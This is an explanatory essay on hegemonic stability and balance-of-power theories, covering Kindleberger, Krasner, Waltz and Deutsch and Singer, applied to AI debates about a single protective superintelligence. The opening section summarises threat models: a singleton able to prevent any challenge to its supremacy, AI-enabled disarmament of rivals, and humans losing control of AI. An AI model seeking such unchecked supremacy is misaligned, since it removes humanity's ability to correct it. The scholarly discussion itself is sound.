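# What hegemonic stability and balance-of-power theories say about the risk of one world power versus many

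## What do "pole", "hegemon" and "singleton" mean, and why compare them?

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether the world is safer with one dominant state, two great powers, or many. Hegemonic stability theory holds that international order is more stable when one state dominates, because that state has both the means and a reason to uphold common rules. Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to arm or form alliances against any state that threatens to dominate them. Many of its adherents see this tendency as weaker states' main protection, and they distrust concentrated power whoever holds it.

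The same dispute now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers argue that a single protective superintelligence would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This hypothetical AI, far more capable than people, would hold supreme power and use it to keep humanity safe. Others think several powers able to check one another would be safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out versions of both arguments in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). One authority could prevent arms races in weapons capable of causing extinction, and could stop a small group with a decisive technological lead from turning it on everyone else. But if that authority went bad, the whole civilization would too. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its competitors overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers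 at home can point to better-run neighbors. A world under one authority would lose those correctives. These arguments resemble the cases for a hegemon and for a balance of power, so each side can draw support from theories about states.

The comparison matters because some experts expect AI to change who holds power. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert views into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect AI systems to take over most AI research, so that even a small lead would grow by itself. The leader would then use its AI for cyberattacks, drone swarms and defenses against nuclear missiles, until it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and shut down their AI programs. Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely accept that timetable but expect people to lose control of the AI. Supporters of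 the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of the work people now do without enabling any one actor to prevail over the rest. If the replacement doctrine is right, the world remains the kind of system that international relations scholars have always studied. If the dominance doctrine is right, the one power on top will be a state or company in command of an AI, rather than an AI that rules for humanity's benefit. Amadori and colleagues add that such a winner might not stay stable internally.

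### Anarchy, hierarchy and the scale between them

In this literature, anarchy means a system of states with no authority above them that can enforce rules. Such a system need not be disorderly. Two neighbors under anarchy may trade, sign treaties and live in peace for a century, but there is no court with police behind it if one of them breaks an agreement. Hierarchy is a system in which one authority can command the others and enforce its commands, as a national government does with its provinces.

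A pole is a state in the top rank of power in its system, and a system's polarity is its number of poles. A multipolar system has three or more poles, a bipolar system has two and a unipolar system has one, and all three are forms of anarchy.

Deciding which states count as poles takes judgment. In *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article on war under American dominance, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro defines a pole as a state that can project military force abroad on a scale comparable with the strongest state. He divides the remaining states into "major powers", which would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if any state launched an all-out attack on them, and "minor powers", which would not. By that test China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and Britain, all nuclear-armed, were major powers in 2011, while Japan was a minor power, in the same class as the Pacific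 island of Niue. Monteiro concedes that the classes are very broad, but he wants them to separate states that can deter the strongest power from states that cannot, and for that purpose a nuclear arsenal matters more than the size of an economy.

The arrangements below run from the least concentrated power to the most.

| Arrangement | Who holds power | Type of system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
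| Multipolar | Three or more poles | Anarchy | Europe in 1914 |
| Bipolar | Two poles | Anarchy | The United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War |
| Unipolar | One pole among many independent states | Anarchy | The United States after the Cold War |
| Hegemonic, in Monteiro's sense | One state that controls how all the others behave abroad | Hierarchy | None worldwide |
| Universal empire | One state that has absorbed all the rivals within its own system of states | Hierarchy | China after Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC |
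| World state | One government over the whole Earth | Hierarchy | None |
| Singleton | One decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy | Hierarchy | None |

A universal empire dominates its own international system, but not necessarily the whole world. The Han dynasty, which ruled China soon after Qin, had no peer in East Asia, while Rome governed the Mediterranean at the other end of Eurasia.

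### Where unipolarity stops

Anarchy gives way to hierarchy between the unipolar and hegemonic rows of the table. A unipole is far stronger than any other state, but its power is still limited. Monteiro quotes Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who did most to make polarity a central idea in the field, as saying that a great power cannot "exert a positive control everywhere in the world". Other states keep considerable freedom of action and may well hold out on questions that matter more to them than to the unipole. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, wrote that unipolarity "implies the existence of many juridically equal nation-states, something an empire denies". Fiji and Samoa, for example, are legally as sovereign as the United States.

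If the unipole became powerful enough to control the external behavior of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system hierarchical. He states that his theory would then no longer apply. Politics would also work differently. Monteiro cites Daniel Nexon and Thomas Wright, who observe that rulers of empires divide subject societies and play them off against one another, whereas independent states would have balanced against the strongest.

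Under this strict definition, the only unipolar system is the one since the end of the Cold War, in which one great power has operated under anarchy without a counterweight. Monteiro does not count France under Louis XIV or Napoleon, because other states could match it in some form of power, as Britain did at sea against Napoleon. Monteiro also excludes the United States between 1945 and 1949. It alone had the atomic bomb for most of that period, but the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. Any general claim about how unipolar systems behave therefore rests on a single case a few decades long.

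"Hegemon" has the least settled meaning of the three terms. Hegemonic stability theorists usually use it more loosely than Monteiro does, to mean a leading state strong enough to set the main rules and get most others to follow them. Monteiro cites an edited volume titled *Two Hegemonies: Britain 1846–1914 and the United States 1941–2001*. Neither country controlled the foreign policy of every other state in those years, and for most of the later period the United States was one of two poles. The evidence for hegemonic stability theory therefore comes mainly from leaders under anarchy, in the upper half of the table, whereas a protective superintelligence would belong at the bottom.

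How much that gap matters depends on whether moving to hierarchy changes the kind of system or only the degree of inequality within it. Waltz (2000) argued that nuclear weapons and shifts in the number of poles, including the one that followed the fall of the Soviet Union, had large effects but did not transform international politics, because states still had to look after themselves. He added that if the system had been transformed, the past would no longer guide the future. An authority able to enforce rules on every state would remove the need for states to look after themselves, so anyone who accepts Waltz's account has reason to be wary of using the record of great powers to judge a singleton's prospects.

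### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He says its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition depends only on what the agency can do. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a treaty body whose members gave it enough force to overrule any of them. The United Nations falls well short, since each of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto enforcement action, and the organization has no army that could coerce them. Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a leader. A moral code that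 tells people to favor others who follow it could spread until everyone had reason to comply, and might then coordinate the world as effectively as a government.

Supreme power also does not have to mean uniform or intrusive rule. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain many agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does. He adds that a superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons. This complicates the comparison with states, because much of what historians know about the harms of empire concerns tax collectors, garrisons and ambitious governors. A machine might rule without any of them, though it might also have failings that no emperor had.

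A world state is not necessarily a singleton. A world government that a large rebellion could overthrow would not qualify, and neither, on Bostrom's account, would one that had independent space colonies within reach. Monteiro's hegemon might not qualify either, since it controls how other states behave abroad but could leave them in control of their taxes and internal affairs.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His historical argument is that human organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and now international bodies, and that continuing this trend would lead to a single top level. The trend is real, but no organization has yet been able to enforce its rules on all the great powers at once. A balance-of-power theorist would expect resistance to grow as an organization came closer to doing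 so.

### Two meanings of "stability"

Scholars who write about polarity have used the word "stable" to mean different things. In 1964 Waltz defined a system's stability by its durability and "the peacefulness of adjustment within it". In his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* he kept durability and dropped peace, and in 1993 he said that combining the two had been a mistake, which he had since corrected. William Wohlforth, who argued in 1999 that American dominance was both lasting and peaceful, went back to the 1964 definition. Monteiro, who thinks that dominance brings its own kinds of war, traces this history in a footnote and decides to avoid the word.

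Europe between 1648 and 1945 shows that a system can be stable in the sense of lasting without being stable in the sense of peaceful. By the usual count, the continent had three or more great powers throughout. Spain and Sweden dropped out of the top rank and Russia and Prussia entered it, but the system remained multipolar for almost three hundred years. It was also among the most violent in history, with the War of the Spanish Succession, the Seven Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars. The bipolar system that followed lasted less than half a century and ended without a war between its two poles. Bipolarity was therefore the more "stable" of the two only if the word means peaceful rather than durable.

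The ambiguity matters more as power becomes more concentrated. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", because surveillance and other security technologies could let it prevent any internal challenge. He means that it could last. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also be stable in this sense, so a singleton's durability is a benefit only if the singleton is a good one.

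### Which outcomes to compare

Peacefulness can be measured in several ways. Counting wars is the simplest, but it gives a border war between two small states the same weight as a world war. Monteiro therefore sorts wars by the rank of the states that fight them. With three ranks (great, major and minor powers), there are six possible pairings, from great power against great power down to minor against minor. A unipolar system has only one great power, so war between great powers cannot occur in it. Judging systems by great-power war alone favors unipolarity by definition, so a fair comparison also has to look at how often the other five kinds of war happen.

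Wars can be less frequent but more severe. Suppose one system has ten wars in a century, each of which kills ten thousand people, while another has a single war that kills ten million. The second has a tenth as many wars but a hundred times as many deaths. This complicates the study of nuclear-armed states, which may fight one another less often because a war between them would be so much worse.

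Systemic collapse is the breakdown of a whole system's political order, as distinct from a war within it. Civil war, fiscal failure or the desertion of provinces can cause it without any attack by a rival state. An empire that has ended war between states across its territory can therefore still collapse, and if it does, there may be no neighboring power of equal standing to take over its functions.

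Statistics about past wars give no rate for human extinction, because even the world wars left the great majority of humanity alive. A theory of war is relevant to extinction only indirectly, for example if it shows that a certain distribution of power makes nuclear war or a reckless arms race more likely. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but lose nearly everything else. A permanent bad singleton would be an existential catastrophe of this kind even if there were no wars under it.

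## Does international order need one dominant power?

Hegemonic stability theory grew out of an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump spread so far and lasted so long because no country was looking after the world economy as a whole. Britain had done so in the nineteenth century but was no longer able to, and the United States was able but unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer".

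*A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a chapter on the history of the field, credits hegemonic stability theory to Kindleberger and two political scientists, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. Robert Keohane named the theory in 1980 but did not accept it. All four use "hegemon" in the looser sense, for a state that leads other independent states without ruling them.

### What a stabilizer does

Kindleberger gave the stabilizer three tasks: keeping its market fairly open to other countries' goods, lending abroad for the long term and lending more when business is bad, and supplying emergency cash in a financial panic. Each task is most expensive when it is most needed. For example, a government that keeps its market open during a recession exposes its own struggling farmers and factories to foreign competition.

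Between the wars, no country did these jobs reliably. In the 1920s American investors lent to Germany, Germany paid reparations to France and Britain, and France and Britain repaid their war debts to the United States. This cycle broke down when American credit shrank late in the decade. Congress raised tariffs sharply in 1930, and other countries followed. Britain abandoned the gold standard in 1931. In 1933 President Roosevelt undercut an international conference on monetary reform by taking the United States off gold shortly before it met. *The World in Depression, a Money View* (2015) recounts that Kindleberger traced Roosevelt's refusal to offer the conference any leadership to an earlier contest on the president's staff, which nationalists had won against internationalists.

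This explanation assumes that the United States could have stabilized the system had it wanted to, which is open to doubt. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, Krasner (1976) calculated that the American share of world trade in the late 1920s was only 26 percent larger than the next country's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about twice its nearest rival's. Krasner left open whether the United States was yet large enough to stabilize the system. Kindleberger also blamed instability already present in the system, so the missing stabilizer was at most one cause among several.

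### Why a large state may pay for everyone

Kindleberger treats stability as a public good, which means that people can benefit from it without paying and that one person's use leaves no less for others. A lighthouse is the usual example. Everyone wants such a good but would rather someone else paid for it.

Suppose that keeping the world's financial system running costs 12 a year and yields benefits worth 30, which states share in proportion to their size. A state with half of the system gains 15, so it will pay the whole 12 if nobody else contributes, and still come out 3 ahead. If there are instead six equal states, each gains only 5, and any state that paid alone would lose 7. If each waits for the others, nobody pays, and the six forgo a net benefit of 18.

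A state will pay alone if its share of the benefits exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is 12/30, or 40 percent. Likewise, the members of a group can all profit if their combined share is above 40 percent.

| Distribution of size | Benefit to each state | Will one state pay alone? | Smallest group that gains by paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with half, five with a tenth each | 15 for the largest, 3 for each of the others | Yes, and it nets 3 | The largest state alone |
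| Six equal states | 5 | No | Three, netting 1 each |
| Thirty equal states | 1 | No | Thirteen, netting less than 0.1 each |

In the top row, the leader carries the whole burden and has a net gain of 3, the same as each small state, which contributes nothing. This is why Kindleberger expected a leader to carry more than its share, and why a leader may come to resent doing so.

### Can a small group replace the hegemon?

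The table also illustrates the main objection to the theory. Among six equal states, any three together gain 15, which covers the cost of 12. If they split the cost, each pays 4, gains 5 and nets 1. If each pays only on condition that the other two do, none has a reason to drop out. A state that withdrew would save 4 but lose its benefit of 5, because the other two would gain only 10 between them and would stop paying too.

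The economist Thomas Schelling called a set of states just large enough to do this a "k-group". Keohane used the idea against Kindleberger in 1984, and the political scientist Duncan Snidal developed it a year later in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985). Snidal pointed out that the theory works only if the issues are public goods and states cannot act collectively. If a few large states can cooperate, one dominant state is only one of several ways to provide the good. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, offers a real example, arguing that a group of great powers took over the American role in the mid-1970s.

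Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline could leave the world better off. A state that pays alone funds only what benefits it more than it costs. Suppose that a further improvement to the financial system would cost 12 and yield 20. A leader with half of the system would receive only 10 and refuse, though the world would have a net gain of 8. If the leader shrank to 40 percent and could no longer act without a partner, it might reach an agreement with a state that had 25 percent. Together they would receive 13, which is more than the cost. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that decline need not end cooperation but thought that Snidal's model failed to support the point, and they proposed another.

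Unlike one large state, a small group of states has to bargain over who pays. Six equal states can form twenty different groups of three, and each state would rather be outside the paying group, where it nets 5, than inside, where it nets 1. In ordinary years the bargaining may only cause delay, but a bank run can do its damage in days. This is one reason Kindleberger thought that cooperation among finance ministers and central bankers was not enough. His case for a single leader is therefore strongest for emergencies, when states have to act quickly and bear an uneven share of the cost.

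States can also avoid the free-rider problem when they can exclude those who do not contribute, as they often can with trade. The United States restricted commerce with the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. The trade talks that ended in 1979 produced new codes on non-tariff barriers (import restrictions other than customs duties), and only countries that signed the codes were entitled to their benefits. A group that can exclude others has less need of a hegemon because it can use the threat of exclusion to make them contribute.

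### Benevolent and coercive leaders

Snidal distinguished a benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory, in which the leader carries the burden of maintaining order and everyone else benefits, from a coercive version, in which the leader uses its strength to make others contribute.

In the example with one large state and five small ones, a leader that collects 2.4 from each small state covers the cost of 12 and keeps its whole benefit of 15, while each small state still nets 0.6. If the leader collects 4 from each, it takes in 20, spends 12 and ends up with 23. Each small state then pays 4 for a benefit of 3 and would be better off with no order at all. The system produces the same good at the same cost in every case, so measuring stability alone would not show whether the leader is generous or extortionate.

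Gilpin and Krasner built their versions of hegemonic stability theory around self-interest. In Krasner's account, a state with a large, advanced economy wants open trade because it gains income and leverage. It depends less on foreign trade than its partners do, so they have more to fear from a threat to cut it off. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, add that states under anarchy worry about who gains more. Even if trade makes two rivals richer, they may restrict it if one fears that the other will turn its larger gain into military power. A state far ahead of everyone else can safely ignore small shifts of this kind.

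A large state may nevertheless find coercion a poor tool. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, modeled two countries with fixed exchange rates. A country that devalues makes its exports cheaper and takes business from the other, but it also damages confidence in the system, and both countries bear that damage in proportion to their size. If, for example, a devaluation shifts business worth 3 and does damage worth 10, one of two equal countries would gain 3 and lose 5 by devaluing, so neither does. If one country has a fifth of the system and the other four-fifths, the small one gains 3 and loses only 2. The large one could devalue in return and recover its 3, but it would lose 8 from the further damage. It therefore accepts the devaluation or pays the small country not to devalue.

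Eichengreen's result fits poorly with hegemonic stability theory. He concluded that, if countries cannot buy one another off, a system of similar-sized countries is the most likely to hold together. A hegemon would not wreck the system itself, but its threats against smaller members would not be believable. He allowed that small countries might behave better than the model predicts, because they depend more on trade and so suffer more when the system breaks down. Even so, the model suggests that hegemons will prefer payments to punishments, and those payments would continually drain the hegemon's resources.

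### How a leader's order ends

Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) turned the idea of a dominant power into a theory of historical change. The theory begins after a great war, when the victor sets up rules for trade, territory and diplomacy that suit its own interests. Other states accept these rules partly because the leader is strong and partly because they benefit too. The United States did this after 1945, when it had the most influence over the design of the new monetary and trade agreements.

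The balance of power then shifts as some states grow faster than the leader, which keeps paying to defend its position. The rules still reflect the old distribution, but states that did not write them hold a growing share of power. Gilpin reasoned that a rising state will try to change the rules for as long as it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. If neither the leader nor the challenger backs down, a major war decides the new ranking and the winner writes the next set of rules.

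The public-goods example adds a reason why order might weaken before any war. If the leader's share of the system slips from 50 to 38 percent, it gains only 11.4 from a good that costs 12, so it will no longer pay for the good alone. Eichengreen's historical work suggests that leadership itself can cause this decline, because a country's efforts to stabilize the system tend to weaken its ability to keep doing so. After World War II, American deficits supplied the dollars that other countries needed for trade. By 1971 persistent deficits had forced Washington to stop exchanging dollars for gold, and the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944 collapsed.

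Gilpin's account covers war as well as economics, and it has much in common with power transition theory, which holds that the danger comes when a challenger catches up. Gilpin also gives no reason to expect any hegemon to last. The order he describes is stable between major wars, and one of those wars eventually ends it.

### Can institutions outlast their founder?

Keohane accepted that American power had helped to create the postwar economic order, but argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that the order did not need that power to continue. He had already argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that rational calculation could explain why sets of international rules grow stronger or weaker. States keep such rules because the rules make agreements easier to reach and cheating easier to detect.

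Suppose that the group of three has a common fund large enough to cover one member's missing payment for a year. A member that secretly withholds its 4 gets the full benefit of 5 that year, instead of a net 1. When the others find out, they end the arrangement, and the cheating member gets nothing afterward. Paying every year is worth more only if the member values next year's gains at 80 percent or more of this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years and the fund covers both, the figure rises to about 89 percent. An inspection body that shortened the delay from two years to one would therefore lead some impatient governments to pay when they would otherwise cheat, without anyone forcing them.

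Defenders of the theory have several replies. Kindleberger titled his 1986 review of the book *Hierarchy versus inertial cooperation*. If cooperation after a hegemon's decline is inertial, it shows only that institutions can last for a while without one. Britain stayed committed to free trade after losing its economic lead, which Krasner attributed to decades of openness that had enriched the bankers and exporters who wanted it and weakened the farmers who might have opposed it. Another reply is that a dominant power built most of these institutions, so their survival does not show that equal states could have founded them. Webb and Krasner also argued that Kindleberger's claim had perhaps not yet been properly tested, since he was mainly concerned with crises, and in the early 1980s the United States still kept its market open and gave emergency finance to indebted countries.

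American decline turned out to be smaller than Keohane and most of his colleagues had believed. The British scholar Susan Strange had called America's lost hegemony a myth, and Keohane later conceded that she had been right and that a book about a world after hegemony belonged to the distant future. This removed much of the evidence from both sides, because an order that survives while its leader is still dominant neither refutes hegemonic stability theory nor shows that institutions can manage alone.

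### What the tests found

Krasner ran an early test that set the agenda for much of the later work. He judged the openness of world trade by falling tariffs, rising trade relative to national income, and less trade locked inside regional blocs. He compared these with the leading economy's relative income per person, total size, and shares of world trade and investment. He then divided the years from 1820 to the mid-1970s into six periods and checked whether trade opened when one economy was pulling ahead.

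| Period | Position of the leading economy | World trade | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain starting to decline | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain declining further | Opening | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States the largest economy | Closing | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States dominant | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States declining | Still opening | No |

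Krasner's theory was right in three cases out of six, which is no better than chance, but its failures follow a pattern. Britain stayed open to trade after its lead had faded, and the United States was slow to open after it had taken the lead. Krasner concluded that policy lags behind power and usually changes only after a catastrophe, such as a depression or a world war. That explanation is plausible, but he worked it out after seeing the results, and with only two hegemons there was no new case to test it on. His theory did not require a hegemon for open trade, which he thought was also fairly likely in a world of many small, highly developed states.

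Eichengreen studied the origins of three monetary systems and found that power explained less than expected. Most countries joined the gold standard after 1870 chiefly because new silver discoveries had cut the price of silver by a quarter in twenty years, which threatened inflation in countries whose money was tied to it. Britain's example and its capital markets made gold more attractive, but Britain did not dictate the system. At the Genoa conference of 1922, a weakened Britain largely shaped the resolutions because the United States had declined to send an official delegation. Bretton Woods is the best case for hegemonic stability theory, since American economic dominance was undisputed, but even then Britain won substantial concessions.

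The period of supposed American decline offered another test. Webb and Krasner found that the United States' share of the main industrial democracies' output fell from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, but was still 40 percent in 1986. They also found that the world economy had not closed. Trade grew about 1.4 times as fast as output in the 1970s and again from 1980 to 1987, almost the same ratio as in the 1960s, and net international bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985. However, growth slowed, exchange rates became less steady, and there were two oil shocks.

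Two Arab oil embargoes show how much American power had mattered before it declined. Arab exporters tried to cut off supplies over the 1967 war with Israel, but failed because the United States had spare wells to make up the shortfall. They tried again over the 1973 war, when the United States no longer had that spare capacity, and succeeded. This comparison is better evidence than the broad averages because the exporters and their method were the same both times, and the main change was in American capacity.

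Webb and Krasner concluded that the record contradicts the theory if the theory means both that stability requires a hegemon and that the United States had ceased to be one. A defender can avoid the contradiction by arguing that the United States was still a hegemon, or that the effects of decline take time. But almost any record can be made to fit if the length of that delay is left open, and Webb and Krasner noted that nobody had yet worked it out.

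In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) used a much larger body of evidence, 77,000 international treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. Their theory, which differs from Kindleberger's, is that countries prefer different policies but trade more when their policies match. Access to a very large market is valuable enough that other countries adjust their policies to suit the country that has it, which also makes them more like one another. In the data, hegemons accounted for a disproportionate share of treaty-making, and treaties tended to come before increases in trade between the countries that signed them. In an earlier version of the study, they also found that countries that had treaties with a hegemon traded more with its other partners.

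These findings are the best statistical support for the weaker form of the theory, in which a dominant state helps but is not indispensable. The order of events does not prove that treaties caused the trade, since governments may sign agreements with countries where they already expect trade to grow. Dominance can end in several ways, and Broner and colleagues single out the rise of a competing hegemon with different preferences as a trigger for fragmentation. A group of like-minded states sharing the lead might do less harm than such a rival.

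### Open markets and peace

Nearly all of this evidence concerns economic order. Krasner measured trade, McKeown (1983) studied tariffs in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Nineteenth-Century Tariff Levels in Europe*, Eichengreen studied currencies, Webb and Krasner looked at trade and finance, and Broner and colleagues counted treaties. None of them tested whether a hegemon prevents war, which calls for statistics on past wars.

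Trade openness is a poor measure of peace. In Krasner's data, trade became more open between 1900 and 1913, and for most countries it reached a share of national income that they had not regained by the 1970s. The First World War began in 1914. Britain, the model of a liberal hegemon, also opened markets by force, which shows up in a tariff index as progress toward openness. It intervened often in Latin America, expanded its colonies into the interior of Africa, and compelled India to join the world economy.

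The strongest case for the theory, the decades after 1945, is also hard to interpret. Webb and Krasner pointed out that the countries that opened their economies to one another were nearly all military allies of the United States and shared an enemy. Each could let its partners grow richer because their wealth strengthened its own side against the Soviet Union. The United States accepted trade barriers in Western Europe and Japan to keep those countries in its camp, and it restricted trade with the Soviet bloc even when American exporters lost business. Because American dominance within the alliance coincided with rivalry between two great powers, economic data from that period alone cannot show how much of the order was due to each.

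## Is a world of two great powers safer than a world of many?

Hegemonic stability theorists credit American leadership for the order after 1945. Balance-of-power theorists focus instead on the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, and disagree about whether two great powers keep the peace better than several.

### Why states resist a dominant power

Waltz's 1979 version of balance-of-power theory assumes that states live under anarchy and that, at a minimum, they want to survive. Nobody will reliably rescue a state from a stronger attacker, so each has to look after itself. A much stronger neighbor is dangerous even when its government is friendly, because the next government may not be. States that can respond therefore build up their own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or find allies, which he called external balancing. The closer one state comes to dominating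 the rest, the more reason the others have to resist it, so bids for dominance tend to fail.

The argument does not require any state to want a balance. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argues that every great power would like to be the strongest, since that is the safest position. A balance forms anyway because they block one another. Waltz compared this to a market, in which competition holds prices down although every firm would like to charge more.

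Coalitions defeated Napoleon, and Germany twice, but only through long and destructive wars. Balance-of-power theory is about whether states keep their independence, and they may have to fight for it. Resisting a would-be conqueror is a public good, so each threatened state is tempted to leave the job to others. Resistance can then come too late, as it did in ancient China, where Qin conquered all its rivals.

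### The case for many powers

Balancing needs at least two powers, but Waltz's premises do not show how many are best. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, the political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964) defended the traditional view that war becomes rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers toward many. They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential characteristics, with no dominant nation, no large-scale war and most of its members surviving. This definition combines durability with peace, and a unipolar system fails it even if it is peaceful.

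Their first argument is that more powers form more relationships, which makes interests more likely to cut across one another. A system of n powers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. When there is only one pair, every quarrel feeds the same rivalry. With more pairs, two governments that dispute a border may also be trading partners and may need each other against a third, which gives both a reason to keep the dispute from ruining the rest of their relationship.

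The second argument is about attention. In a world of n powers, each has n−1 others to watch, so on average it can give each of them 1/(n−1) of the attention it has for foreign affairs. That is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. Deutsch and Singer reasoned that a government must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before the two move toward armed conflict. Adding powers pushes the average share toward or below that minimum.

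But the formula for pairs also gives the number of possible wars, and Mearsheimer used it to argue for bipolarity. Whether more powers mean more wars depends on how quickly the danger within each pair falls as each power divides its attention among more rivals. Suppose that two powers with no others to watch would fight two wars a century. The table gives the expected number of wars between pairs under four assumptions.

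| How the danger in a pair depends on attention | Two powers | Three powers | Five powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| It falls in proportion to attention | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| It falls with the square of attention | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| It stays the same above a 30 percent share and vanishes below it | 2 | 6 | 0 |

If the danger between two powers falls in proportion to the attention they give each other, five powers fight more wars than two, because each pair is a quarter as dangerous but there are ten times as many pairs. Many powers are safer only if danger falls faster than attention does. The last row is closest to the reasoning of Deutsch and Singer, and it makes five powers safer than two but three more dangerous than either. Four would be worse still, with 12 wars, because each power would give every rival a third of its attention, which is still above the threshold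 where danger drops. Deutsch and Singer had not measured that threshold, and in 1964 Singer was still gathering data on the question.

Averages also don't show how unevenly a power may divide its attention among the others. After Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, French generals focused mainly on Germany, even though there were several other great powers to consider. Two powers that fixate on each other in this way can be as dangerous as two powers with no one else to watch.

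Deutsch and Singer extended the argument to arms races, using a model by Lewis Fry Richardson in which each country arms in response to the other. When there are several rivals, a country can respond less strongly to a neighbor's new weapons because it need not assume they are all aimed at it. This advantage is limited because an army raised against one neighbor can usually march against another.

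Their conclusion was more guarded than the traditional one. They thought that even a system of many powers destroys itself in the long run, because wars eliminate members faster than new ones appear. They cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. They still thought a world of two tightly organized blocs was much more dangerous, and they hoped that a shift toward several powers in the 1960s would give humanity time to find a more dependable basis for order.

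### The case for two powers

Waltz argued the opposite the same year in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*. He agreed that two great powers would watch each other constantly but thought this made them safer. Each knows where the threat comes from, notices the other's gains, and can't expect anyone else to resist them. Waltz even found the repeated crises of the Cold War reassuring, because they showed that each side was contesting small changes before they could add up to large ones.

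In 1979 Waltz put more weight on self-reliance. A great power in a bipolar world balances mainly through its own arms, which it controls, whereas in a multipolar world it depends on allies, who may hesitate or defect. China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but neither departure changed the balance between the superpowers much. Losing Austria-Hungary in 1914 would have mattered more to Germany, which had no other dependable ally among the great powers.

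Waltz also argued that governments in a multipolar world tend to miscalculate, because they have to guess who will fight on which side, while those in a bipolar world tend to overreact, because every setback looks like the other side's gain. He considered overreaction the lesser evil, since it wastes money and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can start a general war. But the Vietnam War, which was limited for the United States, killed a very large number of Vietnamese. Waltz's ranking holds for wars between great powers but is much less secure when all wars are counted.

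In his 1990 article *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would grow more violent if the superpowers withdrew. He pointed to imbalances of power, as well as the number of pairs of states that could fight and the risk of miscalculation. Several powers are seldom equal, and two can combine against one, leaving the victim badly outmatched. He later argued that the most dangerous arrangement is a multipolar system in which one member is strong enough to bid for dominance.

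The Cold War is the best evidence that a world of two great powers is safer, but it is one case, and both sides had nuclear weapons for nearly all of it. Earlier pairs of powers did worse. Athens and Sparta fought from 431 to 404 BC, with an interruption, and Rome destroyed Carthage after three wars. Each side knew which rival threatened it, but that did not prevent these wars or the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which each superpower misread what the other would tolerate.

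### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Waltz thought that multipolar alliances could fail in two opposite ways, but he could not say which to expect. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder took up that problem in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). In chain-ganging, a state feels so dependent on an ally that it follows the ally into a war it would not have chosen. In buck-passing, a threatened state holds back in the hope that others will bear the burden of stopping the aggressor.

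July 1914 is their example of chain-ganging. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, and Russia mobilized in support of Serbia. Germany felt it could not let Austria-Hungary collapse, so it declared war on Russia. France was Russia's ally, and the German war plan called for defeating France first by attacking through Belgium. Britain entered the war on August 4, a week after the first declaration.

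In the 1930s the same states made the opposite mistake. Britain relied on the French army and for years planned to send few troops to the Continent. France stayed behind its fortifications and waited for Britain. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939, expecting a long war in the west to exhaust the other powers. France fell within six weeks of the German attack in 1940, and a year later Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

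Christensen and Snyder attributed the difference to leaders' beliefs about warfare. Leaders who think attackers win quickly cannot wait and see, because an ally may collapse within weeks, while those who think defenders have the advantage can stay out and let others fight. Generals before 1914 had great faith in the offensive, and in the 1930s memories of the trenches made the defense look strong, but both beliefs turned out to be wrong.

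The explanation fits these two crises well, though it was designed with them in mind. It also partly supports Waltz's critics, because it implies that the number of powers does not predict behavior unless one also knows what their leaders think. Defenders of multipolarity can add that Europe before 1914 was no longer the flexible system Deutsch and Singer had in mind, because its great powers had mostly sorted themselves into two alliances, which removed many of the cross-cutting ties. Waltz's defenders can reply that multipolar systems harden in this way when their members become frightened.

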